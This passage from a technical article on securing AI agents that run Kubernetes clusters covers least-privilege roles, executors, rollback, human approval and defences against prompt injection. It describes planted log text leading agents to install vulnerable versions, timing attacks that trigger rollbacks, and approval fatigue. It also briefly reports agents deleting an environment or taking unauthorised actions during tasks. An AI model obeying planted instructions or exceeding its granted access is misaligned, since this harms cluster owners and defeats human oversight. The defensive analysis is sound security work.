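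Eliyahu and colleagues proved some requirements for the systems they tested and found violations of others. They had to alter the systems to suit the verifier, so they warn against treating the violations as faults in the original systems. whiRL requires a policy that always makes the same decision in the same state, and a network that has no internal memory and is built from simple functions. If engineers cannot describe the environment exactly, they can define $T$ to allow more than the environment does. Proofs remain valid, but a violation may involve events that could never happen.

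A search limited to $k$ steps can also miss a violation that takes longer. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addressed this with k-induction and applied its methods to the same three systems. In k-induction, the verifier shows that no bad state occurs in the first $k$ steps, and that any $k$ safe steps in a row are followed by another safe step. Together these rule out a bad state at any later time.

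No proof about DeepRM could establish isolation between tenants, however, because it never chooses a machine.

### Comparing a policy with itself

More recent work has widened the range of inputs that a proof can cover. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, point out that earlier tools mostly checked behaviour around individual inputs that an expert had picked. Their tool, diffRL, compares two runs of the same policy across a whole range. For every input $x$ in the range and every permitted change $s$,

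$$f(\pi(x), \pi(x+s)) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's action, $f$ measures how the two actions differ and $d$ is the largest acceptable difference. This can express robustness, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the action. It can also express that an action should move in one direction, for instance that an autoscaler should not remove copies of a service when load rises.

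diffRL turns the property into a separate search for each pair of actions that would violate it. One of its test systems picks among six levels of video quality. If a small disturbance may change the quality by two levels at most, 12 of the 36 ordered pairs are violations. The verifier has to show that none of the 12 can occur. diffRL sends the searches to three kinds of verifier, because each can solve some that the others cannot, and records "unknown" if a verifier needs more than ten minutes.

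A robustness proof would be useful for cluster schedulers because it could rule out changes in their decisions that performance charts would miss, like those Khilji and colleagues caused in DeepRM.

Zangooei and colleagues tested policies for video streaming, wireless networks and internet traffic control, but not for cluster scheduling. The policies they cite with separate actions choose among 6 to 30 actions. For a policy that chose among 1,000 machines, there would be a million pairs of machines to consider. The order of machine numbers also has no meaning, so an engineer would have to define which changes of machine are harmful, such as a move onto hardware that an untrusted tenant uses. A useless policy can also pass the robustness check, for example one that always picks the same machine.

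### When the cluster changes after the check

Every check before an action relies on a view of the cluster that may be out of date by the time the action happens. For example, the solver may find 1,024 free megabytes on a machine two seconds before another workload takes them.

Kubernetes can partly protect against changes made between a check and an update. Each object has a version number, and a controller can attach the number it last read to its update. The API server rejects the update if the object has changed since. This prevents two controllers from silently overwriting each other's work on one object, but security often depends on several objects. For example, a checker might approve moving `checkout` to a harmless account named `shop-reader`, and an administrator might then bind that account to a powerful role. Because the Deployment's version number has not changed, the API server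 accepts the update, and `checkout` gets permissions that the checker did not review.

Sun and colleagues met a similar problem in their RabbitMQ controller. They first tried to keep the number of servers from falling by rejecting any new description that asked for fewer. But a user could delete a large installation and request a smaller one under the same name. If Kubernetes had not yet removed the old installation, the controller would find it and shrink it, breaking the rule even though the new description had passed the check. They fixed this by making the controller wait until the old installation was gone.

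Wu and colleagues propose giving each action a contract that specifies what must be true beforehand, which permissions the action may use and what must be true afterwards. The contract would also refer to particular versions of the cluster's state or to reserved resources. For `checkout`, it could include the versions of the new account's role bindings. An executor would recheck these versions immediately before acting and stop if any had changed. This reduces the risk of acting on outdated bindings, but they could still change during the action unless other changes to them are blocked. The proposal is a research direction and has no test results yet.

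### Completing a repair and fixing the fault

After a change, monitoring should establish whether it had the intended effect. The share of tasks completed can be a misleading measure, because a procedure can finish three of its four tasks and still leave the service down. AIM's repair procedures completed 71.9 per cent of their tasks, but 25 per cent of the repairs succeeded.

Partial failures accumulate quickly. If a procedure had four tasks and each succeeded independently with probability 0.719, all four would succeed in only

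$$0.719^4 \approx 27\%$$

of attempts. This is an illustration, not an explanation of AIM's result, because real tasks depend on one another. Even a procedure that finishes every task will fail if it rests on the wrong diagnosis. AIM's developers kept a person in the loop for operational use.

Other systems check the outcome before they stop. ARM checks a service's measurements after each repair before treating the service as recovered. In its tests, small edge machines sometimes lacked the capacity to restore normal performance, and a report of completed tasks would not have shown this. IntentContinuum likewise keeps monitoring until the application meets its target again.

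These checks measure service quality. After the change to `checkout`, memory pressure would fall and customers could pay again, so each check would pass. To catch the new service account, a monitor would have to compare each workload's permissions before and after the change and treat an unexplained increase as a failed repair.

### Trying a change on a few copies first

In a staged rollout, an orchestrator applies a change to a small part of a service, checks the results and continues only if they are acceptable. If `checkout` runs as 20 copies and the change breaks the first one, about 5 per cent of requests fail instead of all of them.

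Security failures do not shrink in the same proportion. One copy with `shop-installer`'s token is enough to take over the cluster. An attacker who sends 100 requests, each with a 5 per cent chance of reaching the altered copy, will reach it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

A trial is safer if outsiders cannot reach it. Wu and colleagues mention a study by Marcano and others that tested resilience at production scale but injected faults only into isolated test traffic. Doing the same here would keep customers' requests away from the altered copy of `checkout`. Administrators would also have time to notice the account, but only if they checked permissions as well as response times.

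### Undoing an agent's actions

If a change makes things worse, the orchestrator can try to restore the earlier state. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a group of language-model agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The agents are coordinated by a state machine, a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. According to AgentWiki's *DevOps Incident Agents*, one of the agents is an "undo agent" that handles rollback.

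The system's main safety property is "transactional no-regression". A transaction is a group of actions that a system treats as one unit. In simplified form, if $h$ measures how badly the service is failing, the system keeps a transaction only if

$$h(\text{after}) \le h(\text{before}),$$

and otherwise undoes it. An agent can then try an uncertain repair, return to the starting point if it fails and try another. *STRATUS* reports that this improved autonomous repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability and scaling, includes properties that allow rollback among the practices it recommends for AI agents.

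The protection depends on what $h$ measures. If $h$ counts failing requests, the change to `checkout` lowers it and the system keeps the change. Designers could include a workload's excess permissions in $h$, but the system might then accept a few new permissions in return for faster service, as a learned scheduler may trade isolation for speed. A separate requirement that permissions never increase would prevent this.

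The component that undoes a change also needs permission to alter workloads and restore old versions. The attacker in AIOpsDoom wanted to use this kind of permission, and planted text that recommended installing older, vulnerable software. A false alarm that triggered a rollback could have the same result, so the orchestrator should check the version it is about to restore for flaws that have become known since that version last ran.

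### Why rollback cannot recall a secret

Suppose the change to `checkout` takes effect at 10:00. At 10:01 an attacker exploits a flaw in the service, takes the `shop-installer` token and copies every Secret in the cluster. An administrator notices at 10:05 and restores the old Deployment. The service again has its original account and memory limit, but the attacker still has the copied Secrets.

A rollback changes the state of the cluster. It cannot reach information that has left it. If $C$ is the cluster's state and $K$ is what the attacker knows, the sequence is

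$$(C_0, K_0) \rightarrow (C_1, K_0) \rightarrow (C_1, K_1) \rightarrow (C_0, K_1).$$

The three steps are, in order, the change, the theft and the rollback. The rollback returns $C$ to its starting value but not $K$.

The stolen token may soon stop working, because Kubernetes normally ties such tokens to the pod that received them and rejects them once the pod is gone. But a database password from the copied Secrets will work until someone changes it, and it may work from outside the cluster, where Kubernetes cannot control its use.

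The attacker may also have altered other objects. Between 10:01 and 10:05, they could have used the token to create a new account with its own binding to `cluster-admin`. Restoring the `checkout` Deployment would leave that account in place, because the account is not part of the Deployment. Restoring the whole cluster from a backup would remove the account, but would also bring back any passwords that administrators had replaced after the theft.

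Administrators instead have to make the stolen information useless, which they can do by replacing passwords and keys and revoking long-lived tokens. They can also search the audit log for anything the attacker created. How much work this takes depends on what the workload's account could read. The attacker would have obtained one list of settings under the original `checkout` account, whereas under `shop-installer` administrators would have to replace every credential stored in the cluster.

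## How few permissions can an orchestrator work with?

In the `checkout` example, the amount of cleanup after the theft depended on what the service's account could read. A company can limit such damage by giving each program only the rights its task needs. An agent that resizes a service needs very few rights, but the simplest setup gives it many more.

### Changing a size and nothing else

Suppose the web shop wants an agent to decide how many copies of `checkout` to run and how much processor time and memory each copy gets. An administrator could let the agent edit the service's Deployment, but the agent could then also replace the program or switch the service account. Kubernetes offers narrower rights through subresources, parts of an object that have their own permissions.

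| Right | What its holder can change |
|---|---|
| Patch `deployments` | The number of copies, their processor and memory limits, the program, its service account and the Secrets it mounts |
| Patch `deployments/scale` | The number of copies |
| Patch `pods/resize` | The processor and memory settings of pods that are already running |

A role for the agent could combine the last two:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
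kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-resizer
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/resize"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

An attacker who took over this agent could not run their own program or use another account's permissions. Extra copies of `checkout` run the same program under the same account as the existing ones, so the agent's effective permissions are no broader than its listed ones.

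The role still lets the agent resize every pod in `shop`. The first rule is limited to one Deployment, but the second can't list individual pods in advance because Kubernetes generates their names. Moving `checkout` to its own namespace would fix this.

RBAC also can't limit how many copies the agent requests. The agent could request zero, which would shut down the shop's checkout, or 10,000, which would be expensive. An admission policy on scale requests could keep the number between 2 and 20, and a quota could cap the total processor time and memory that the namespace may request.

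Resizing, which became stable in Kubernetes 1.35, released in December 2025, also has the practical drawback that it changes only running pods. If the agent raises a pod's memory limit from 512 to 1,024 megabytes and the pod later fails, the Deployment replaces it with a pod limited to 512 megabytes. The agent could propose a lasting change to the Deployment for an engineer to apply. Alternatively, the company could use the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, a Kubernetes add-on that sets pods' sizes when they are created. The add-on needs permission to alter new pods, so this option moves a powerful permission from the agent to conventional code without removing it.

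### Splitting the agent in two

To choose a size, the agent has to read metrics and perhaps logs, which may contain text from outsiders. The company can keep that text away from the credentials that change things by running two programs. One contains the language model and only reads. The other, the executor, is a short conventional program that makes the changes. An administrator could set them up as follows:

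1. Create an account named `checkout-reader` that can read pods, their logs and their metrics in `shop`. It gets no access to Secrets or to `nodes/proxy`, through which a "read" permission can run commands.
2. Create a second account for the executor and give it the `checkout-resizer` role.
3. Bind both roles with RoleBindings in `shop`, so that neither account has rights in other namespaces.
4. Run the two programs in a separate namespace where no other team can create pods, since anyone who can create pods there could use either account.
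5. Give the executor tokens that expire after a few minutes.
6. Let the reading program send the executor only a service name and the wanted numbers.

If a planted log line now misleads the model, the worst the model can send is a bad number. If a flaw in the model's tool server leaks a token, as in `mcp-server-kubernetes`, an attacker who steals it gets access to an account that can read some logs.

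Short-lived tokens help less than the other steps. Kubernetes can issue tokens that last only ten minutes, so a token found in an old backup is useless. But the attacker in the `checkout` example needed only about a minute to copy every Secret, and an attacker who controls the executor can keep requesting new tokens.

InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends a similar combination. Each agent runs in its own Job and gets narrow, short-lived credentials from Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets. Administrators extend an agent's authority over four phases, starting with "shadow mode" and ending with autonomous operation. In shadow mode, an agent typically makes recommendations that nobody carries out, so a company can compare them with its engineers' decisions before granting any write permission.

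### Whose rights should the agent use?

An agent that serves several teams needs rights in several namespaces, which makes it a potential confused deputy. Suppose it can resize services in `shop` and `warehouse`, but an employee named Ana may change only `shop`. If Ana asks the agent to shrink a service in `warehouse`, the API server will allow the agent's request because it checks only the agent's account.

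The agent could act as Ana through Kubernetes' impersonation feature. The API server would then apply her permissions and refuse the request. But if an administrator made the request, the agent would act with that person's full rights. Amazon engineers had given Kiro their own permissions in much the same way before it deleted an environment.

A safer rule allows only what both the agent and the user may do:

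$$P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}}.$$

The executor can enforce this by sending the API server a SubjectAccessReview, a request that checks whether Ana may make the change, and then acting under its own narrow account only if she may. This way, Ana can't reach `warehouse`, and an administrator can't use the agent to delete anything. The executor has to get the user's identity from the login system. If it relied on the model's text, an attacker could plant a line claiming that an administrator had made the request.

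This rule does not help when an alert or a timer starts the agent, because no user made the request. The agent's own role is then the only limit, which is a reason to keep that role small even in a company that checks users' rights.

### An executor that accepts four actions

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, built and tested a separate executor for Kubernetes. A planner, which may be a set of rules or a language model, reads a summary of the cluster's state and proposes one action in a fixed format. Conventional code then decides whether to carry it out. The executor accepts four actions:

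| Action | Limit per plan |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | One copy |
| Raise a service's processor allowance | 0.1 of a processor |
| Evict a pod, so that it restarts elsewhere | One pod |
| Return a service to its previous program image | No increase in capacity |

Before it acts, the executor also checks the namespace's quota, a list of services it must not touch and the number of repairs already under way. For evictions, it checks that enough copies of the service will remain.

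Habibi and Leon-Garcia recorded 78 proposals from language models, and the checks allowed 77. The rejected proposal asked for three extra copies when the limit was one. They also submitted 11 inputs designed to break the rules, including requests to delete a namespace and to add 99 copies, and the checks rejected all 11. This is a small test of an easy case, because the inputs they describe were malformed, incomplete, outside the list or over a limit. None was a permitted action aimed at a harmful result.

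The executor's account also needs broader permissions than the four actions use. ARBITER adds copies through the scale subresource, but it edits the Deployment's template to change the processor allowance or restore an older image. Kubernetes has no narrower right for either edit, so the account needs the right to patch Deployments, which also allows changing the service account that the pods run under. The model can't make that change because the executor's code offers no such action, but an attacker who found a flaw in the executor could.

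A company therefore has to choose how much to trust the executor. The API server enforces the `checkout-resizer` role's limits even if the executor is compromised. ARBITER's actions let the executor repair more kinds of fault, but they also make its code part of the security boundary, so that code deserves a careful audit.

### Deciding which actions need a person

ARM, one of the repair agents that Wu and colleagues reviewed, lets administrators require approval for particular actions. For example, a company could let ARM restart a service unattended but require approval to move it. Tests on a controlled cluster of cloud and edge machines support the claim that ARM can make repairs within limits, but they do not show whether it can resist an attacker who tries to misuse its permitted tools.

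TAR, a system for responding to security threats, divides work by risk instead. A language model classifies each threat by urgency. Software responds automatically to threats of low and medium urgency, and security experts deal with the rest. *A Novel LLM Approach of Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Response* (Hu, Zhuang and Guo, 2025) tested a prototype in a simulated public cloud with real threats from production systems. The prototype automatically classified 97.8 per cent of threats, compared with 77.8 per cent for manual methods, and handled low- and medium-urgency threats 17 per cent better.

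Coverage is the share of threats that receive a classification, whether or not it is correct. The model's label determines whether a person looks at the threat, so an attacker who got a serious threat labelled as minor would avoid expert review. ARM is less exposed to this because administrators decide in advance which actions need approval, and the model can't relabel them.

ARBITER has a similar weakness in one of its settings, which can send a proposal for approval if the planner's confidence is below a threshold (0.95 in the deployed version). The planner supplies its own confidence score, and a model that has accepted a false diagnosis may be very confident. Habibi and Leon-Garcia avoided relying on this score in their experiments by requiring approval for every plan.

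Bilal and colleagues suggest recording such choices in an "operational assurance contract". It covers the tools and checks that define each of their levels of autonomy, and adds the evidence an agent needs before it acts, an execution budget, and requirements to test, undo and log changes. They synthesized the contract from the literature and do not count it as tested evidence.

### Permissions that change with the task

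Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that writing limits into an agent's standing instructions is an unreliable substitute for restricting its permissions. In one study of such instruction files, between 84 and 96 per cent of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the agent. In another, software that condensed long conversations kept on average only 17 per cent of users' constraints. An agent might therefore lose the instruction "never change service accounts" halfway through a long incident, whereas an RBAC role doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

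RBAC roles usually stay the same from one task to the next, so they have to cover everything an agent might do. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a way to give an agent a smaller set of permissions for each task. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tool calls the task should need, including limits on their arguments.
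2. Conventional software compares every call with the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, the model may propose a new policy based on what the agent has learned.
4. A solver determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not.
5. If it allows none, the software adopts it automatically. Otherwise the new policy needs approval.

For example, an employee might ask an agent to resize whichever service is slow. The first policy would allow the agent only to read measurements. Once the agent identified `checkout` as the slow service, the model could propose permission to set its number of copies between 2 and 20, and somebody would have to approve the addition. If a planted log line then led the model to propose permission to change the service account, the solver would detect that this also expanded the policy.

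Administrators can add general rules, such as a ban on changing service accounts, that override the task's policy. This resembles mandatory access control, in which an organisation sets limits that individual users and their programs can't waive.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, workplace messages and office files, and ASB covers ten kinds of agent. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user.

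| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

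The limits had little effect on ordinary work. Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks, and that other models lost little or nothing when there was no attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) separately tests Progent, with manually written policies, alongside its own system, APC. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of workspace tasks with Progent, and 58.8 and 86.7 per cent with APC.

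The AgentDojo benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it achieves its full goal. According to *Bounded Agents*, an undefended agent sometimes made the malicious call but lacked the data to complete the attack, so the benchmark scored the attack as a failure. AgentDojo's success rates may therefore understate how often agents misbehave, and in a cluster, a single unauthorised call could be harmful even if the attacker's plan later failed.

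The larger gap is that neither benchmark involves a cluster. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed all non-sensitive reading tools by default. An operations agent would need a more careful definition of "non-sensitive" because logs and configuration files can contain passwords. Progent checks calls before they reach the tools, so a command-injection flaw in a tool server could still turn an allowed call into a different command. An attacker who steals the agent's token can bypass Progent completely. A narrow RBAC role would still limit the damage in both cases.

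### Judging an action by what came before it

Actions that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query a database and send email. If it reads customers' personal data and then emails somebody outside the company, it may leak the data even though each action is permitted.

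AARM is a proposed specification for software that intercepts every action and judges it against the session so far, including the user's original request and the data the agent has read. The software would then make one of five decisions:

- allow the action
- deny it
- modify it
- defer it until more information is available
- require stronger authorisation, for example from a person

It would also keep a tamper-evident record of each action, its context and the decision.

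Context could make the checks more permissive as well as stricter. A rule might normally forbid deleting records, but AARM could allow the deletion if the user had asked the agent to clean up test data. As an example of a deferred action, Errico describes an agent starting to replace credentials outside the usual maintenance period, which might be a legitimate response to a theft or part of an attack.

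For the web shop, such a system could detect that an agent read a customer's support ticket and then proposed changing an unrelated service. But it would have to infer the user's intent, which is much harder to define than a limit on the number of copies. If a language model makes that judgement, planted text might mislead it too.

Errico says the goal is to define what an AARM system must do, not to build one. None of the four contributions listed is an experiment, so the paper gives no attack success or task completion rates to compare with Progent's.

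### When the agent needs a permission it lacks

Engineers may not be able to predict what a repair will need. In Progent, Shi and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks when each policy stayed fixed from the start than when it could expand. They give the example of an agent told to carry out the tasks in an email. The tools it needs depend on the email's contents, which it has to read first. Similarly, an engineer often can't tell which tools an outage will require before investigating it.

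The experiments with ARBITER show that an orchestrator can leave a fault in place because it lacks the permission to fix it. Habibi and Leon-Garcia released a faulty version of one service in a test application and compared ARBITER with Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which can change only the number of copies of a service. In one test, the faulty version used too much processor time. The autoscaler raised the number of copies to five in every run, which kept requests flowing but didn't remove the fault. ARBITER, using its rules and not a language model, restored the old version in all five runs, in about 79 seconds on average.

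In the other test, the faulty version was slow but used little processor time. The autoscaler did nothing, and the service handled 183 of 400 requests a second. ARBITER again restored the old version every time, and the service averaged 398. The autoscaler failed because it monitored only processor use, so this result is weaker evidence about permissions.

An agent with only the `checkout-resizer` role could not have restored the old version in either test. The company could add a rollback action to its executor, as Habibi and Leon-Garcia did, but the executor would then need broader rights. It could instead leave rollbacks to on-call engineers, who would need an emergency account with wider permissions. That account should expire quickly and alert colleagues whenever somebody uses it.

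Waiting for a person to approve a plan also delays recovery. ARBITER's times do not include this delay because the test software approved the plans automatically. In the second test, the difference between 400 and 183 requests a second means about 13,000 requests lost for every minute of delay. That figure is an average over a run that included healthy periods, so the loss during the fault itself would have been greater. For a fault like this one, a company might reasonably let the executor restore a recent version unattended, though a request for access to Secrets can wait for an engineer.

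### People who approve everything

Human approval protects a cluster only if people read what they approve. Errico cites research in which reviewers who faced too many requests began approving them automatically or abandoned oversight. Errico also cites attacks that change what the reviewer sees so that it no longer matches what the agent will do.

Progent reduces the number of approval requests, since only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. Whether that is few enough depends on the agent's speed. Errico writes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. If an agent made 200 and each led to a policy update, that rate would still produce 12 approval requests a minute.

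Progent's main results are more reassuring on this point. They assume that the reviewer approves everything, and attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. One reason is that the model writing the policies often didn't propose the permission the attacker needed, so the reviewer couldn't approve it by mistake. An attacker who knew about Progent could target that model directly. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and report that Progent still reduced the success rate substantially, but they acknowledge that mistaken approvals and vague requests can leave an agent with more permissions than it needs.

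Approvals also have to be hard to forge or reuse. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent can't modify, and recording how many times the agent has used each approval. Without that count, an agent approved to restart `checkout` once could restart it repeatedly. Existing logs make it hard to check afterwards how approvals were used. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents' logs rarely included approvals and never included the times of events.

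An approval request should show the exact change, not the model's explanation of it. In an attack like AIOpsDoom, a reviewer who saw that the change installed an older version of the database would have a reason to object, even if the model's diagnosis was convincing.

### Harm within the permitted actions

Even a perfectly enforced list of allowed actions permits harm if an attacker can get the agent to use one at the wrong time. ARBITER's rules call for proposing a rollback when a service becomes too slow within 240 seconds of a change to its program. If that change was an urgent security fix, an attacker who slowed the service with a burst of traffic just after the update might get ARBITER to restore the vulnerable version. The attacker would not need to plant any text, and the proposal would be within every limit. Habibi and Leon-Garcia did not test this attack, but the possibility is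 another reason to check an old version for known flaws before a rollback.

Changes that are each within the limit can also add up. ARBITER may add only one copy per plan, but 20 successive plans could add 20 copies unless the namespace's quota stopped them. A limit on total changes per hour would prevent this, although it might also block a legitimate response to a sudden rise in customers.

Tests that measure only whether an agent finishes its task will not reveal such problems. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of office work in which agents often produced the correct result but also took an unauthorised action on the way. They propose keeping a detailed record of what the agent received and did, which helps investigators after an incident but doesn't prevent one.

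Narrow permissions reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do and make that harm easier to list. A hijacked agent with the `checkout-resizer` role could shut down the shop's checkout, leave its pods short of resources or run up a bill. An engineer could reverse the first two in minutes. If the same agent could edit the Deployment, it could cause the `shop-installer` theft, which a rollback could not undo.

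### Official guidance

Official guidance recommended least privilege before companies put AI agents in charge of clusters. The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide*, which the US National Security Agency and CISA last revised in 2022 as version 1.2, advises administrators to create separate roles for users, administrators, developers and service accounts, and to give each only the permissions it needs. It also recommends keeping audit logs and leaving service-account tokens out of pods that don't need them. These measures also apply to an agent's account, but the guide doesn't cover planted instructions or approval of a model's proposals.

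Companies don't have to follow the guide unless a contract or regulator requires it. A stricter counterpart is control AC-6 in Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. It requires least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an operations agent well. US federal agencies must apply the control to systems they rate as having moderate or high potential impact. Private companies can adopt the catalogue voluntarily.

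Neither document specifies how narrow an agent's role should be. An auditor could confirm that the web shop's agent has its own account and role, but would still have to decide whether "necessary" means editing the whole Deployment or only changing its number of copies.
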